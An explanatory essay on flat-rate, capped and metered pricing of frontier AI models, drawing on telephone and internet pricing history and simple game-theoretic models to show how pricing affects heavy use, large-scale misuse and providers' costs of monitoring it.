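# Flat-rate and usage-based pricing of frontier AI models, and their effects on large-scale misuse and the cost of monitoring it

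## How is access to frontier models sold, and what is heavy misuse?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most customers cannot run one on their own machines, so a small number of companies run them in data centres and sell access over the internet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best-known providers. They charge in two basic ways. A flat-rate subscription costs the same every month however much the customer uses, up to a cap. Metered pricing, also called usage-based pricing, charges for each unit of use.

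Telephone companies and internet providers had to choose between flat-rate and usage-based pricing long before AI companies did. With AI models, the choice also matters for misuse. Spam and fraud are profitable only at large scale, and the price of each additional request is part of their cost. Looking for them also costs the provider money, and its pricing may change both how much it can spend on the search and how much it gains from finding misuse.

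### Tokens and their prices

Providers measure use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing*, a guide for developers, puts a token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000.

Each token costs the provider computing time. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and every new token takes another round of calculation through the whole model. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, treat the energy cost of an answer as proportional to its length:

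cost of answer ≈ (energy cost of one token) × (number of tokens)

They base this on earlier measurements and their own experiments. Providers also have other costs, such as hardware maintenance, which they can spread across answers. If cost rises linearly with an answer's length, a fixed price per token is the natural way to charge, because a price that covers one token covers an answer of any length. This pricing also ties the provider's revenue to a token count that the provider makes itself. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. "Damascus" might be two tokens or four, and a customer who sees only the word cannot tell which count is right.

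A metered bill usually has three prices, including one for input tokens and one for output tokens. Input tokens are what the customer sends, including attached documents and the earlier part of the conversation. Output tokens are what the model writes back. Each output token is priced higher because it ties up the provider's chips for longer. The model can process many input tokens in parallel, but it has to generate output tokens one at a time. Both companies charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on their current flagship models, though these are list prices and don't measure the companies' own costs.

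The third price is for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. A chat program or coding agent sends the same growing history back with every request, so caching it saves a lot of money. Anthropic charges 25% more than the input price to store text for five minutes, or double the input price to store it for an hour, and then a small fraction of the input price each time the model reuses it. In one of its examples, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents, including 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the cost falls to 52.5 cents.

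These are list prices in dollars per million tokens in late 2026:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic, and those for Sol and Luna from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. On 23 November, that list still showed the older GPT-6 Astra at $10, $1 and $50. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from a price tracker, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Prices in the table vary widely, with output from Fable costing eighty times as much as output from Luna.

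### Free tiers, subscriptions, the API and business contracts

The cheapest form of access is a free tier. Anyone in a supported country can use Claude for free after signing up with an email address. Anthropic gives free users its Sonnet and Haiku models, reserves the stronger Opus and Fable for paying customers, and describes the free allowance only as "limited".

Providers also sell subscriptions with capped use. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* gives a price of $20 a month in the United States, with one usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Max costs $100 a month and has five times Pro's weekly allowance, while Ultra has ten times Pro's. IntuitionLabs' *Claude pricing* (2025), a consultancy's guide updated in December 2026, lists Ultra at $200 a month. All three plans therefore charge $20 a month for each multiple of Pro's weekly allowance, though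 Max and Ultra also include monthly credits for metered use. Ultra has no five-hour limit for accounts that Anthropic has verified, an early example of a provider loosening a cap in return for knowing who the customer is. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

Subscribers cannot easily tell how much use their fee buys. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, describe the fee as buying a stock of hidden credits. Each combination of model and token type uses up credits at its own rate, but the subscriber sees only a meter that runs from 0 to 100%. The share of the cap that a subscriber uses is called utilisation. Because the rates differ from the per-token prices, the same plan is worth more for some kinds of work than for others, and full use of it can be worth many times the fee. Providers can also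 change the rates without announcing it. When OpenAI reopened its $200 plan to new subscribers in autumn 2026, it kept the price but lowered the allowance, so each unit of use cost more.

Software developers mostly buy access through an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model, and they pay for every token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the company's strongest generally available model as $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. Both companies halve the token price for customers who can wait for their requests to be processed in batches. A Pro subscription doesn't include API use, so someone who wants both pays for each separately.

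Large organisations buy access through business contracts. Under OpenAI's token-based agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, the customer pays for what its employees use. For GPT-6 Astra, a million tokens cost $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. These match the API rates, but individual agreements can include discounts. Anthropic also bills its usage-based Enterprise plans at standard API rates, plus a seat fee. *Claude API pricing*, a guide from CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, gave that fee as $20 in August 2026. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, so the biggest buyers may well pay less per token than the public price.

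### Marginal and average price

The marginal price is what one more unit of use costs the customer. The average price is the total bill divided by the number of units used. The two are equal when use is metered at a fixed rate, but under a flat fee the marginal price is zero and therefore lower than the average price.

In this example, two people use Claude Opus 5.5, one sending 10 requests a month and the other 10,000. Each request has 2,000 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens. On the API, a request costs 0.8 cents for input and 1 cent for output, or 1.8 cents in all. The table compares API pricing with two versions of a $20 subscription. The first has a cap that neither person reaches. The second has a cap of 4,000 requests, after which the customer can buy more at API rates. Both caps are invented, since a real cap depends on the model and the length of the messages.

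| Tariff | Requests a month | Monthly bill | Average price | Price of the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered API | 10 | $0.18 | 1.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Metered API | 10,000 | $180 | 1.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| $20, cap not reached | 10 | $20 | $2.00 | zero |
| $20, cap not reached | 10,000 | $20 | 0.2 cents | zero |
| $20, cap at 4,000, then API rates | 10 | $20 | $2.00 | zero |
| $20, cap at 4,000, then API rates | 10,000 | $128 | 1.28 cents | 1.8 cents |

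Under the high cap, the light user pays a thousand times as much per request as the heavy user. The subscription becomes cheaper than the API at about 1,100 requests a month, so someone who knows they will send fewer has a reason to choose the API. Once a user has paid the subscription fee, the decision to send another request depends on the marginal price, which is zero for both subscribers until they reach the cap.

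The marginal price jumps when a subscriber reaches the cap. If the provider sells no extra use, the price is in effect prohibitive, because the subscriber cannot buy another request until the limit resets hours or days later. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that subscribers who turn on "usage credits" can continue past the limit at standard API rates until they reach a spending limit they chose or run out of money in the account. Economists call a fixed fee combined with a price per unit a two-part tariff, and this version includes an allowance. The allowance can be zero, as it is for Pro subscribers using Fable. They get the model only through usage credits, so they pay for it from the first token, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly limits on it.

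A cruder way past a cap is to open a second account. Someone who can open accounts freely pays $20 for each additional allowance, and the cap limits them only to the extent that the provider can tell the accounts belong to the same person.

### Heavy use, heavy misuse and severe misuse

A high volume of requests does not by itself show that a customer is doing anything wrong. In 2025 a subscriber to Cursor, a coding tool built on models from several companies, asked on the company's forum why a new plan had cut them off. A reply on the company's behalf in the thread, *Just confused on usage in this new plan*, put the customer's use at about one request every 90 seconds, day and night, which was exceptional even compared with the top 0.1% of users. The reply suggested automation or a shared account, both of which Cursor's terms forbade. The customer answered that the account had only ever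 logged in from their home and office, and that they had bought the top plan because they were a heavy user. The thread does not establish who was right.

Heavy traffic has since become even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further copies of a model that work on parts of the job. One engineer with a lawful project can now generate traffic that a few years ago would have looked like the work of a criminal operation or a small company.

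Heavy misuse breaks the provider's rules or the law and depends on large volume. Bulk spam and mass fraud qualify because most messages get no reply and the sender profits only from the few that do. Unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission, also qualifies. A single output adds almost nothing to the new model's training, so the copier has to collect a great many. The provider partly sets the boundary between heavy misuse and lawful heavy use. Running a script all night is normal on an API, but it was a breach of contract under terms like Cursor's.

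Low-volume severe misuse is a different problem. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 knows enough about biology, chemistry and computer security that people could misuse it to build bioweapons or carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a handful of good answers. Twenty long exchanges with Fable, each with 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, cost $5.60 at list price. If Anthropic raised its prices tenfold, they would cost $56, which would hardly deter anyone planning an attack, while a business's monthly API bill would rise from $180 to $1,800. Some severe misuse is also high-volume. An attacker who sets agents to probe thousands of networks does severe harm and buys a lot of tokens, so for the purposes of pricing that is heavy misuse.

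Price directly affects misuse only to the extent that the misuse takes many tokens or many accounts, because a million tokens cost the same whether they contain a novel or instructions for making a toxin. To counter dangerous misuse that takes only a few requests, providers use controls that depend on what the request contains and who is asking. Anthropic automatically passes many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and it lets security teams and life scientists apply for fuller access through verification programmes.

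Abuse monitoring means finding and stopping misuse. Software screens requests and answers, people review some of what it flags, and the provider checks accounts for signs of who is behind them and how they are used. Monitoring depends on records, so Anthropic by default requires customers using Fable models to accept 30 days of data retention.

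## What did earlier networks learn about flat and metered rates?

Telephone companies were already arguing with their customers about flat rates in the 1880s. *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2000) describes how the Bell System, which held the American telephone patents, tried different tariffs and concluded that metering would earn it more in large cities. Early exchanges cost more per subscriber as they grew, so heavy calling was a burden. One public notice said that unlimited service tied up the wires with unnecessary calls and led to "much borrowing of telephones by parties who are not subscribers". Cursor raised similar suspicions in its 2025 reply to a heavy user.

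When the telephone company in Rochester, New York, replaced flat rates with metering in November 1886, almost all of its customers gave up their telephones, and they did not come back until it restored flat rates in May 1888. The same dispute arose again over home internet access in the 1990s, and by then economists could run experiments on it.

### The argument for metering

Economists who wanted to meter the internet started from congestion. Someone downloading a big file on a busy network minds their own wait, but has no reason to mind the wait they cause for everyone else. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994), in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, turned this into a model of any shared resource with limited capacity, such as a file server. Person i uses an amount xᵢ, everyone together uses X, and the capacity is K. Delay depends on the load, Y = X/K, so doubling both traffic and capacity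 leaves the delay unchanged. In a simple version of the model, each person's benefit is

vᵢ(xᵢ) − D(Y)

where vᵢ(xᵢ) is what the person's own use is worth to them and D(Y) is the cost of delay, which is the same for everyone. One more unit of traffic raises the load by 1/K. If D′(Y) is the rate at which the cost of delay rises with the load, and n people share the network, then:

cost to the sender = D′(Y)/K

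cost to everyone = n × D′(Y)/K

A flat-rate user keeps sending data until another unit is worth no more to them than the extra delay it causes them. On a network of 1,000 people, their own delay is a thousandth of the group's total. If another gigabyte delays each person by an amount worth a hundredth of a cent, the group loses 10 cents, but the user will send it even if it is worth only one cent to them.

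MacKie-Mason and Varian propose charging for each unit of traffic what it costs everyone, so that people send only what is worth more to them than that cost. The revenue also helps the provider decide when to add capacity. In their model, expansion is worthwhile whenever congestion charges bring in more than the value of the existing capacity, priced at the cost of the next unit. A quota can also relieve congestion, but it raises no money for expansion.

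In *Some FAQs about Usage-Based Pricing* (1994), MacKie-Mason and Varian argue for charging for usage when the network is busy. They say the price should be zero when nobody is waiting, because carrying extra traffic then costs almost nothing. They also say providers should recover fixed costs, such as leased lines, through fixed fees.

Their other complaint about flat rates was unfairness. A flat fee has to cover the average customer's share of the costs, so people who use less than average pay for those who use more. The gap in use can be very wide. Chu and Chang (2007), in *Time-of-day Internet-access management*, studied a dormitory network at National Taiwan University with 5,535 users and no charge for use. The heaviest 8% used on average about 12 times more than the others, which works out to roughly half of all traffic. The university already had a daily quota when it collected these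 figures.

MacKie-Mason and Varian expected metering to spread through competition. If one network began charging by use, its heaviest users would move to networks that didn't and congest them until those networks had to charge by use too.

### Why flat rates survived

In the American telephone market, competition pushed Bell toward flat rates. After its patents ran out in 1894, independent companies entered with lower prices and flat rates, and Bell had to do the same. Flat rates were more common among Bell's customers where the independents had won more of the market. A 1905 investigation in New York concluded that unlimited service was unfair to small users and financially unsound, but most of the country kept it.

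The Bell System tried again in the 1970s, this time with large trials. It usually offered three plans. The cheapest included a few free calls and charged high rates after that, while the most expensive was a flat rate for unlimited local calls. To the company's surprise, most people stayed on the flat rate, including a majority (typically over 60%) of those who made hardly any calls and would have saved the most by switching. Some states later passed laws that stopped companies from withdrawing flat rates.

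Flat-rate bias is economists' term for choosing a flat fee even though metering would cost less. Odlyzko reports three explanations from the Bell trials. A flat fee insures the customer against a sudden large bill, for example when a son home from college spends all day on the phone to his girlfriend. People also overestimate how much they use a service. And many dislike having to decide whether each call is worth the money. Odlyzko thinks insurance matters most.

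Some customers who pay more under a flat rate are choosing sensibly, because they also use more. Maillé and Tuffin (2015), in *Users facing volume-based and flat-rate-based charging schemes at the same time*, model people who can choose between a flat fee and a price per unit. Scaled up to everyday amounts, one of their examples has a flat fee of $2 and a metered price of 20 cents. Someone who would use 12 units if they were free buys only 8 on the meter and pays $1.60. The other 4 units are worth 40 cents to them in total, which is the difference between the two bills, so they don't mind which plan they have. Anyone with more demand takes the flat plan, and people with less take the meter or buy nothing. This can't explain the Bell customers who hardly ever called anyone and so were paying for calls they didn't make.

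People choose a plan partly by how much they expect to use it, so a simple comparison of flat-rate and metered customers exaggerates the effect of metering. Heavy callers would have called more than others on either plan. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987) dealt with this in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service* by modelling a household's choice of plan together with the number and length of its calls.

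The cost of billing was another reason to avoid metering. Using estimates from 1990, MacKie-Mason and Varian put the cost of the capacity for one more call at a busy time at 0.5 to 1 cent. Listing that call on an itemised bill cost another 0.7 to 1.2 cents, while counting it without listing it cost only 0.1 to 0.2 cents. Most of the money in the business still went on lines and switches, and billing took only about 6% of AT&T's long-distance revenue in 1984. The internet seemed harder to meter because it splits traffic into small packets. Telephone-style accounting would have needed about 2,500 records for the equivalent of a one-minute call.

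A flat rate can also earn the provider more. Odlyzko gives the example of Alice, who wants two megabytes a month from each of ten websites. The first site is worth 40 cents a month to her, the second 80 cents, and so on up to $4 for the tenth. If her provider charges by the megabyte, the most it can get from her is $12. At $1 per megabyte, for instance, each site costs her $2 a month, so she visits only the six that are worth at least that much to her. A flat fee of $22 a month captures the value of all ten.

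That result depends on the extra traffic costing the provider almost nothing. If each megabyte cost $1 to carry, the provider would make only $2 from the flat fee, because Alice would download 20 megabytes. If it charged $1.60 per megabyte instead, she would buy six megabytes and it would make $3.60.

### What happens to use when the price changes

AOL, then one of the largest American internet providers, switched from hourly charges to a flat monthly fee in October 1996. Its customers had averaged 14 minutes a day online that summer, and a year later they averaged 40. AOL didn't have the capacity for this. Some subscribers who couldn't get through sued, and the company had to stop recruiting new customers while it expanded. The web was growing quickly at the time, so the new tariff doesn't account for all of the increase. But French home users, who still paid by the minute, averaged only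 about 15 minutes a day in September 1997.

Britain moved from flat to metered rates in 1920, when the Post Office began charging for local telephone calls. Calls per line fell suddenly by about a third, and the decline began before the charges took effect.

The Internet Demand Experiment, or INDEX, gave researchers much more control over the price. Richard Edell and Pravin Varaiya ran it in Berkeley in the late 1990s with more than 70 people who had digital telephone lines. In one phase, 56 participants had a free week and then six weeks of paying 0.1 to 20 cents for each megabyte they received. Odlyzko calculated averages from the raw data. Participants averaged 193 megabytes of downloads in the free week. They downloaded 143 megabytes a week, or 26% less, at prices below 1 cent per megabyte, and 64 megabytes, or 67% less, at 1 to 2 cents. Higher prices had much less additional effect.

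At 2 cents per megabyte, all of the free week's traffic would have cost only about $4. However, each average is based on just 14 or so weekly observations, and the free week came first, so some people may have downloaded extra while it was free. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

Edell and Varaiya (1999), in *Providing Internet access*, concluded from the experiment that flat rates waste resources and make light users subsidise heavy ones. Odlyzko reads the same data as evidence that people dislike meters. In another phase, participants could pay a flat fee to avoid metering, and on average they paid considerably more that way, even though they could see their spending immediately and change plans every week. The disagreement is about how much the lost downloads were worth to users. If they were worth very little, metering freed up capacity and users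 lost almost nothing, but if people gave up downloads they valued because the meter bothered them, it did real harm.

A much larger study of home broadband suggests that most of the lost use has little value. Aviv Nevo, John Turner and Jonathan Williams published the study in 2016 and summarise it in Microeconomic Insights' *Demand for residential broadband*. They had hourly records for about 55,000 subscribers of one American internet provider. Subscribers on the new plans paid a monthly fee that included a data allowance, then a price for each gigabyte beyond it. The researchers used these subscribers' behaviour to estimate how much different kinds of household valued data and speed.

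Nevo, Turner and Williams estimated that the average subscriber would use 66 gigabytes a month if service were free, compared with 48 under the existing plans. Free service would be worth $165 a month to that subscriber, or about $2.50 per gigabyte, but the same subscriber would pay only 36 cents a month for one more gigabyte of allowance. People get most of the benefit from the uses they value most, and charging for usage mainly removes the rest. They found that usage-based pricing lowered use without leaving subscribers much worse off than under unlimited plans, though it generally moved some of the benefit from subscribers to the provider. How much it moved depended on the fees they assumed for the unlimited plans.

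Metering also reduced use and limited growth among the heaviest broadband users, according to *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband*, in which Malone, Turner and Williams tracked more than 75,000 subscribers. These subscribers were ordinary households, so the result may not apply to spammers, whose response to a price depends on how much each message earns.

### Data caps and two-part tariffs

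Providers often combined the two schemes. AT&T WorldNet, an internet provider, sold a plan for $9.95 a month that included 10 hours online and charged 99 cents for each additional hour. Its main plan cost $19.95 a month for unlimited use, so the smaller plan was cheaper for anyone who spent less than about 20 hours a month online. A two-part tariff like this keeps the entry price low for light users and makes heavy users pay for most of the usage they add.

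A high enough cap feels like a flat rate to most people. In spring 1998, WorldNet limited its $19.95 plan to 150 hours a month, with the same 99-cent charge beyond that. Only about 5% of customers used more, but they took up a disproportionate share of its modems, which were its biggest expense. Early the next year the company brought back unlimited access at $21.95, but it didn't publish figures on who bought the plan. Odlyzko guesses that many customers who never came near 150 hours were willing to pay $2 more not to have a limit.

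Caps also affect subscribers who haven't reached them. Someone who has used most of their allowance halfway through the month knows that another film tonight may mean an extra charge later. Economists call this expected future cost a shadow price. Nevo, Turner and Williams measured its effect by comparing usage on the last day of one billing month with that on the first day of the next, when the allowance resets. Subscribers who were very close to their allowance used about 20% less on the last day than on the next day. Those with plenty left used about 10% more on the last day, since any unused data would expire. Usage hardly changed among those who were already well over their allowance and so paying for each gigabyte.

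AI subscriptions with weekly limits should produce the same pattern. A subscriber with half the week's allowance left on the last day can use it at no extra charge, so they may as well give an agent jobs that weren't worth doing earlier in the week.

A cap on total use does little to shift use away from busy hours. The Taiwanese university gave each student one gigabyte a day of normal service and moved any further traffic into a slower class. The network was still congested because students used their quotas in the busy hours. Chu and Chang show one student whose quota refilled at 6 a.m. and ran out by 4 p.m. Others planned more carefully, but they also wanted to be online when everyone else was. The researchers proposed making each byte use up more of the quota at busy times. They modelled this as a leader-follower game in which the network manager sets the rates in advance and the students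 respond.

Some businesses paid for their busiest moments instead of their total traffic. UUNet, which sold internet connections to companies, measured traffic every five minutes, threw out the highest 5% of readings for the month, and charged according to the highest one left. A customer whose reading was below 128 kilobits per second paid $1,300 a month, and one above 512 paid $3,000. Businesses can accept such complex pricing more easily than households because they can have a specialist watch the bill. But when Sprint announced in 1998 that it would charge businesses by volume for a new data service, its customers protested so strongly that it withdrew the plan.

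### Spare capacity and the value of heavy users

The most profitable pricing scheme depends partly on how full the network is. In *Pricing Access Services*, Essegaier, Gupta and Zhang compare flat fees, usage prices and two-part tariffs for businesses such as internet providers and fitness clubs, where customers pay for access to a shared facility. They assume that some customers use the facility far more than others, that capacity is limited, and that an extra minute of use costs almost nothing while there is spare capacity.

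When capacity is short, the provider has to consider how much each customer pays per unit of capacity. Suppose a light user would pay $10 a month for one unit and a heavy user would pay $50 for ten. The heavy user brings in more money but only $5 per unit, so the provider would rather serve light users. If the heavy user would pay $150, or $15 per unit, the provider would prefer the heavy user.

Essegaier, Gupta and Zhang find that when light users are worth more per unit, the provider should choose a flat fee or a two-part tariff, depending on whether it is short of capacity, and should never charge for usage alone. When heavy users are worth more, the best choice may be a flat fee, or a usage price that is sometimes combined with a payment to new customers for joining. Once an industry has built enough spare capacity, only flat fees can last, whichever group is more valuable. A provider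 with spare capacity gains little by discouraging use, which helps explain why home internet access could settle on flat rates even though the congestion argument was sound.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

The biggest difference is that another telephone call at a quiet hour costs the company almost nothing, while every AI token takes computing time and energy. That weakens the commercial case for flat rates, as it did for Alice's provider once each megabyte cost $1 to carry. The result about spare capacity also doesn't apply directly to AI, because even a provider with idle chips would pay for the electricity to run them. There is little sign of spare capacity anyway, since providers cap their subscribers' use and OpenAI has already cut one plan's allowance.

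MacKie-Mason and Varian's model gives a rough idea of how an AI provider might divide its charges. In a competitive market where firms only break even, they find that

share of costs covered by subscriptions = 1 − (cost of one more unit of capacity ÷ average cost of a unit)

If a network has expensive lines but can add capacity cheaply, the fraction is small and subscriptions cover most of the cost. Serving twice as many tokens takes roughly twice as many chips, so for that part of an AI company's business the fraction is close to one, and usage charges should cover nearly all of the cost. Training a model, however, costs the same no matter how many people later use it, so a fixed fee is a reasonable way to help pay for it. The economic model therefore leaves room for an AI subscription but gives little support for including unlimited use.

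The old objection that billing for usage costs too much is weaker for AI. A provider can count tokens automatically as it processes a request, and billing should cost little compared with the price of the request, which can be a cent or more. Providers already offer half-price batch rates for work that can wait, a crude form of the congestion pricing that economists proposed for the internet.

People probably still dislike meters as much as they did in Rochester. Someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter doesn't want to wonder whether the next question is worth 2 cents, and might well pay more each month to avoid that. Software has no such aversion, and it doesn't need rest. AOL's customers were online about an hour a day by early 2000, and no telephone user could talk for more than 24 hours a day. An AI agent can work for days and run many copies of itself at once, so a few flat-rate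 customers could use far more, relative to everyone else, than the heaviest student users did in Taiwan.

It is harder to say whether light or heavy users of AI are worth more for the capacity they use. Among subscribers, light users clearly are, because they pay the same fee and use much less. With capacity short, that points to a two-part tariff, which is close to what Anthropic sells when it adds usage credits to a capped plan. But some businesses use enormous numbers of tokens and pay API rates for all of them. A plain usage price makes more sense for those customers, so a provider that serves both groups has good reason to keep offering both kinds of pricing.

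## How does a provider set prices when heavy users drive up costs?

A provider announces its prices first, and its customers then decide whether to sign up and how much to use. Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the provider) sets the terms and followers (its users) respond, like the network manager and the students in Taiwan.

Solving the game starts with working out how much each user would use the model at any given price. The provider can do the same calculation, so it compares the results of different prices and picks the one that leaves it best off. A provider that just multiplied today's use by a higher price would overestimate its revenue, because some users would cut back or leave.

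Users can also affect one another, for example by slowing the service down. Each user's best choice then depends on what the others do, so solving the users' step means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no user could do better by changing only their own.

### Nine light users and one heavy user

Suppose that x units of use are worth θx − x²/2 dollars to a user, where θ (theta) measures how much the user wants the service. The first bit of use is worth θ dollars per unit, and this value falls by a dollar with each unit used. There are nine light users with θ = 4 and one heavy user with θ = 20, and every unit costs the provider $2. The example leaves out congestion for now.

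If the price is p dollars per unit, a user carries on until another unit is worth only p:

θ − x = p, so x = θ − p

What they gain after paying is (θ − p)²/2. Anyone whose θ is below the price buys nothing.

Under a flat fee, the marginal price is zero, so the light users take 4 units each and the heavy user takes 20. These 56 units cost the provider $112, so the break-even fee for ten users is $11.20. But 4 units are worth only $8 to a light user (4 × 4 − 4²/2), so the light users leave rather than lose $3.20 each. The heavy user's 20 units are worth $200, so that user stays, and the break-even fee rises to $40, the cost of their usage. This is adverse selection, in which a uniform fee drives away the customers who cost the least to serve. If there were also users in between, the fee would rise in steps, and each rise would push out the next-lightest group.

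Some real customers would stay anyway because they dislike metered pricing. If the only alternative were no service, a light user would keep the subscription if they would pay at least $3.20 to avoid a meter. If a rival sold units at $2 each, the light user could gain $2 by buying there, so they would have to be willing to pay at least $5.20 to avoid a meter.

If the provider instead charges $2 per unit, its cost of supplying a unit, each light user takes 2 units and gains $2, while the heavy user takes 18 and gains $162. Total surplus, the value of all use minus the cost of supplying it, is $180. Under the flat fee it would have been $160 if everyone had stayed. The $20 difference comes from the last two units each person uses when extra units are free. Together those two units are worth $2 to the user but cost $4 to supply, so each of the ten people wastes $2. Under the flat fee, total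 surplus is still $160 after the light users leave, because the use each one gives up was worth $8 and cost $8 to supply.

A provider that wants a profit will charge more than $2. If it can set only one price per unit, it has to decide whether to keep the light users. At any price below $4, everyone buys something and profit is (p − 2)(56 − 10p), which peaks at $32.40 when the price is $3.80. Above $4, only the heavy user buys and profit is (p − 2)(20 − p), which peaks at $81 when the price is $11. It therefore charges $11 and drops the light users.

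| Tariff | Each light user's use | Heavy user's use | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $11.20, if all stayed | 4 | 20 | $0 | $160 |
| Flat fee of $40 | 0 | 20 | $0 | $160 |
| $2 per unit | 2 | 18 | $0 | $180 |
| $3.80 per unit | 0.2 | 16.2 | $32.40 | $163.80 |
| $11 per unit | 0 | 9 | $81 | $121.50 |

Metering is better than a flat fee here when the price equals the cost, but worse when a monopolist sets the price. At the monopolist's price of $11, the heavy user gives up nine units that are each worth more than the $2 they cost to provide.

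Pricing gets more complicated when there are more kinds of user. In *Usage-Based Pricing of Packet Data Generated by a Heterogeneous User Population*, Honig and Steiglitz simulated 100 users who shared one queue and had different budgets and tolerances for delay. Revenue rose with price as long as everyone stayed, dropped when a user left, and then rose again. The price that earned the most was roughly the lowest one at which delay almost disappeared.

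### Fees, allowances and second accounts

Few AI companies charge only one price per unit. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing, covers 29 companies built around AI that publish their prices, and 16 of them sell subscriptions with a usage quota. Another 23 on its list publish no prices.

The provider in the example can earn much more from the heavy user by charging a fee. A flat $200 fee would make $160 in profit, only $2 less than charging $162 plus $2 per unit. *The Price of Simplicity* (Shakkottai, Srikant and colleagues, 2008) studies this kind of loss in communication networks. It compares the revenue from a flat entry fee with the most a provider could collect, and describes where the loss is small. *Price of Simplicity under Congestion* (Lee, Mo and colleagues, 2012) finds that the loss can be extremely large when users slow each other down.

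A capped subscription can produce as much total surplus as metering at cost. Suppose the provider sells 2 units for $4 and additional units at $2 each. The light users subscribe, use their 2 units and stop. The heavy user buys another 16 units, and total surplus is again $180. Anthropic's capped plans with usage credits have the same structure, although the API rates it charges for credits may not equal its costs. The cap also has to be about right. If the plan included 4 units for $8, light users would use all 4 and gain nothing.

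A profit-seeking provider would choose a much smaller allowance. Suppose it knows it has nine light users and one heavy user but can't tell which is which. It offers two plans and lets people choose, so it has to make the small plan unattractive to the heavy user. The most profitable small plan contains only 0.22 units and costs 86 cents. The big plan costs $158.44 plus $2 per unit, which is just low enough for the heavy user to choose it over the small plan. The provider's total profit is about $162.22.

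This pricing only works if each person can buy just one plan. If the heavy user could open accounts freely, they would buy 72 small plans and get 16 units for about $62, instead of paying $194 for 18 units on the big plan. The provider's profit would drop to about $34. A provider with capped plans therefore has a commercial reason to find out who holds its accounts, even if no customer breaks the law.

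### What congestion adds

Heavy use can also slow the service for other users. Suppose each unit of use causes a delay that costs each of the ten people 2 cents. Users already take their own 2 cents into account, so the right price is $2.18, which covers the provider's $2 cost and 18 cents for the delay to the other nine.

At that price, light users take 1.8 units each and the heavy user takes 17.8. Total use is 34 units, so each user loses 68 cents to delay, more than half of it caused by the heavy user. A light user ends up 98 cents better off, compared with $2 without congestion. Under a flat fee, total use would be 55.8 units. Light users would already have a reason to leave because they would be paying for other people's use, and losing $1.12 each to delay would give them another.

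The 2 cents is the same for every unit in this example, but it varies on a real system. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two requests with the same number of tokens can delay other users by different amounts, depending on when they arrive, whether they come in bursts and what is already in the cache. A uniform price per token can't reflect these differences, though batch discounts and reserved capacity come closer.

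Başar and Srikant, in *A Stackelberg Network Game with a Large Number of Followers*, solve a game in which delay rises steeply as a network fills up. They allow for several links in a row, with some users crossing all of them and paying for each, but one link is enough to show how it works. A user who sends traffic at rate x gets

w log(1 + x) − 1/(C − X) − px

The first term is the value of the user's own traffic. The weight w is larger for people who want more, and the logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the last. The second term is the user's loss from delay, where C is the link's capacity and X is all users' combined traffic. It equals the average delay in a standard model of a queue with random arrivals. On a link with a capacity of 100, going from 50 to 55 units raises the delay by about a tenth, while going from 90 to 95 doubles it. The last term is what the user pays,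 at price p per unit.

The users' step comes first. Each user increases their traffic until the value of a little more equals the price plus the extra delay that they themselves will suffer:

w/(1 + x) = p + 1/(C − X)²

Everyone's choice depends on X, and Başar and Srikant prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium. In equilibrium, no user would gain by changing only their own choice. The proof adds terms to each user's payoff that depend only on what other people do, so they don't affect the user's own decision. With these terms added, every user is maximising the same function, which has a single peak at the equilibrium.

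The common function adds up the value that all users get but subtracts the delay only once, although every user suffers it. So if the price is zero, users send more than is best for them as a group, as MacKie-Mason and Varian also found.

The provider's step is then fairly easy. Each price produces one level of total traffic, so the provider can look for the level of traffic that brings in the most revenue, pX, and read off the price that produces it. Başar and Srikant show that there is one best level. They can write the answer as a formula when there is one unit of capacity per user. With a single link and w = 8 for everybody, the formula gives these results:

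| Users, and units of capacity | Price | Share of capacity in use | Delay cost per user | Revenue per unit of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.18 | 78% | 0.56 | 3.25 |
| 64 | 4.06 | 94% | 0.26 | 3.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 | 99% | 0.10 | 3.97 |

The larger network is fuller, slightly cheaper and faster. In MacKie-Mason and Varian's model, doubling both traffic and capacity left the delay unchanged. Here it halves the delay, because delay depends on the number of spare units, which also doubles. The provider uses part of this advantage to fill the link further, and users get the rest as shorter waits.

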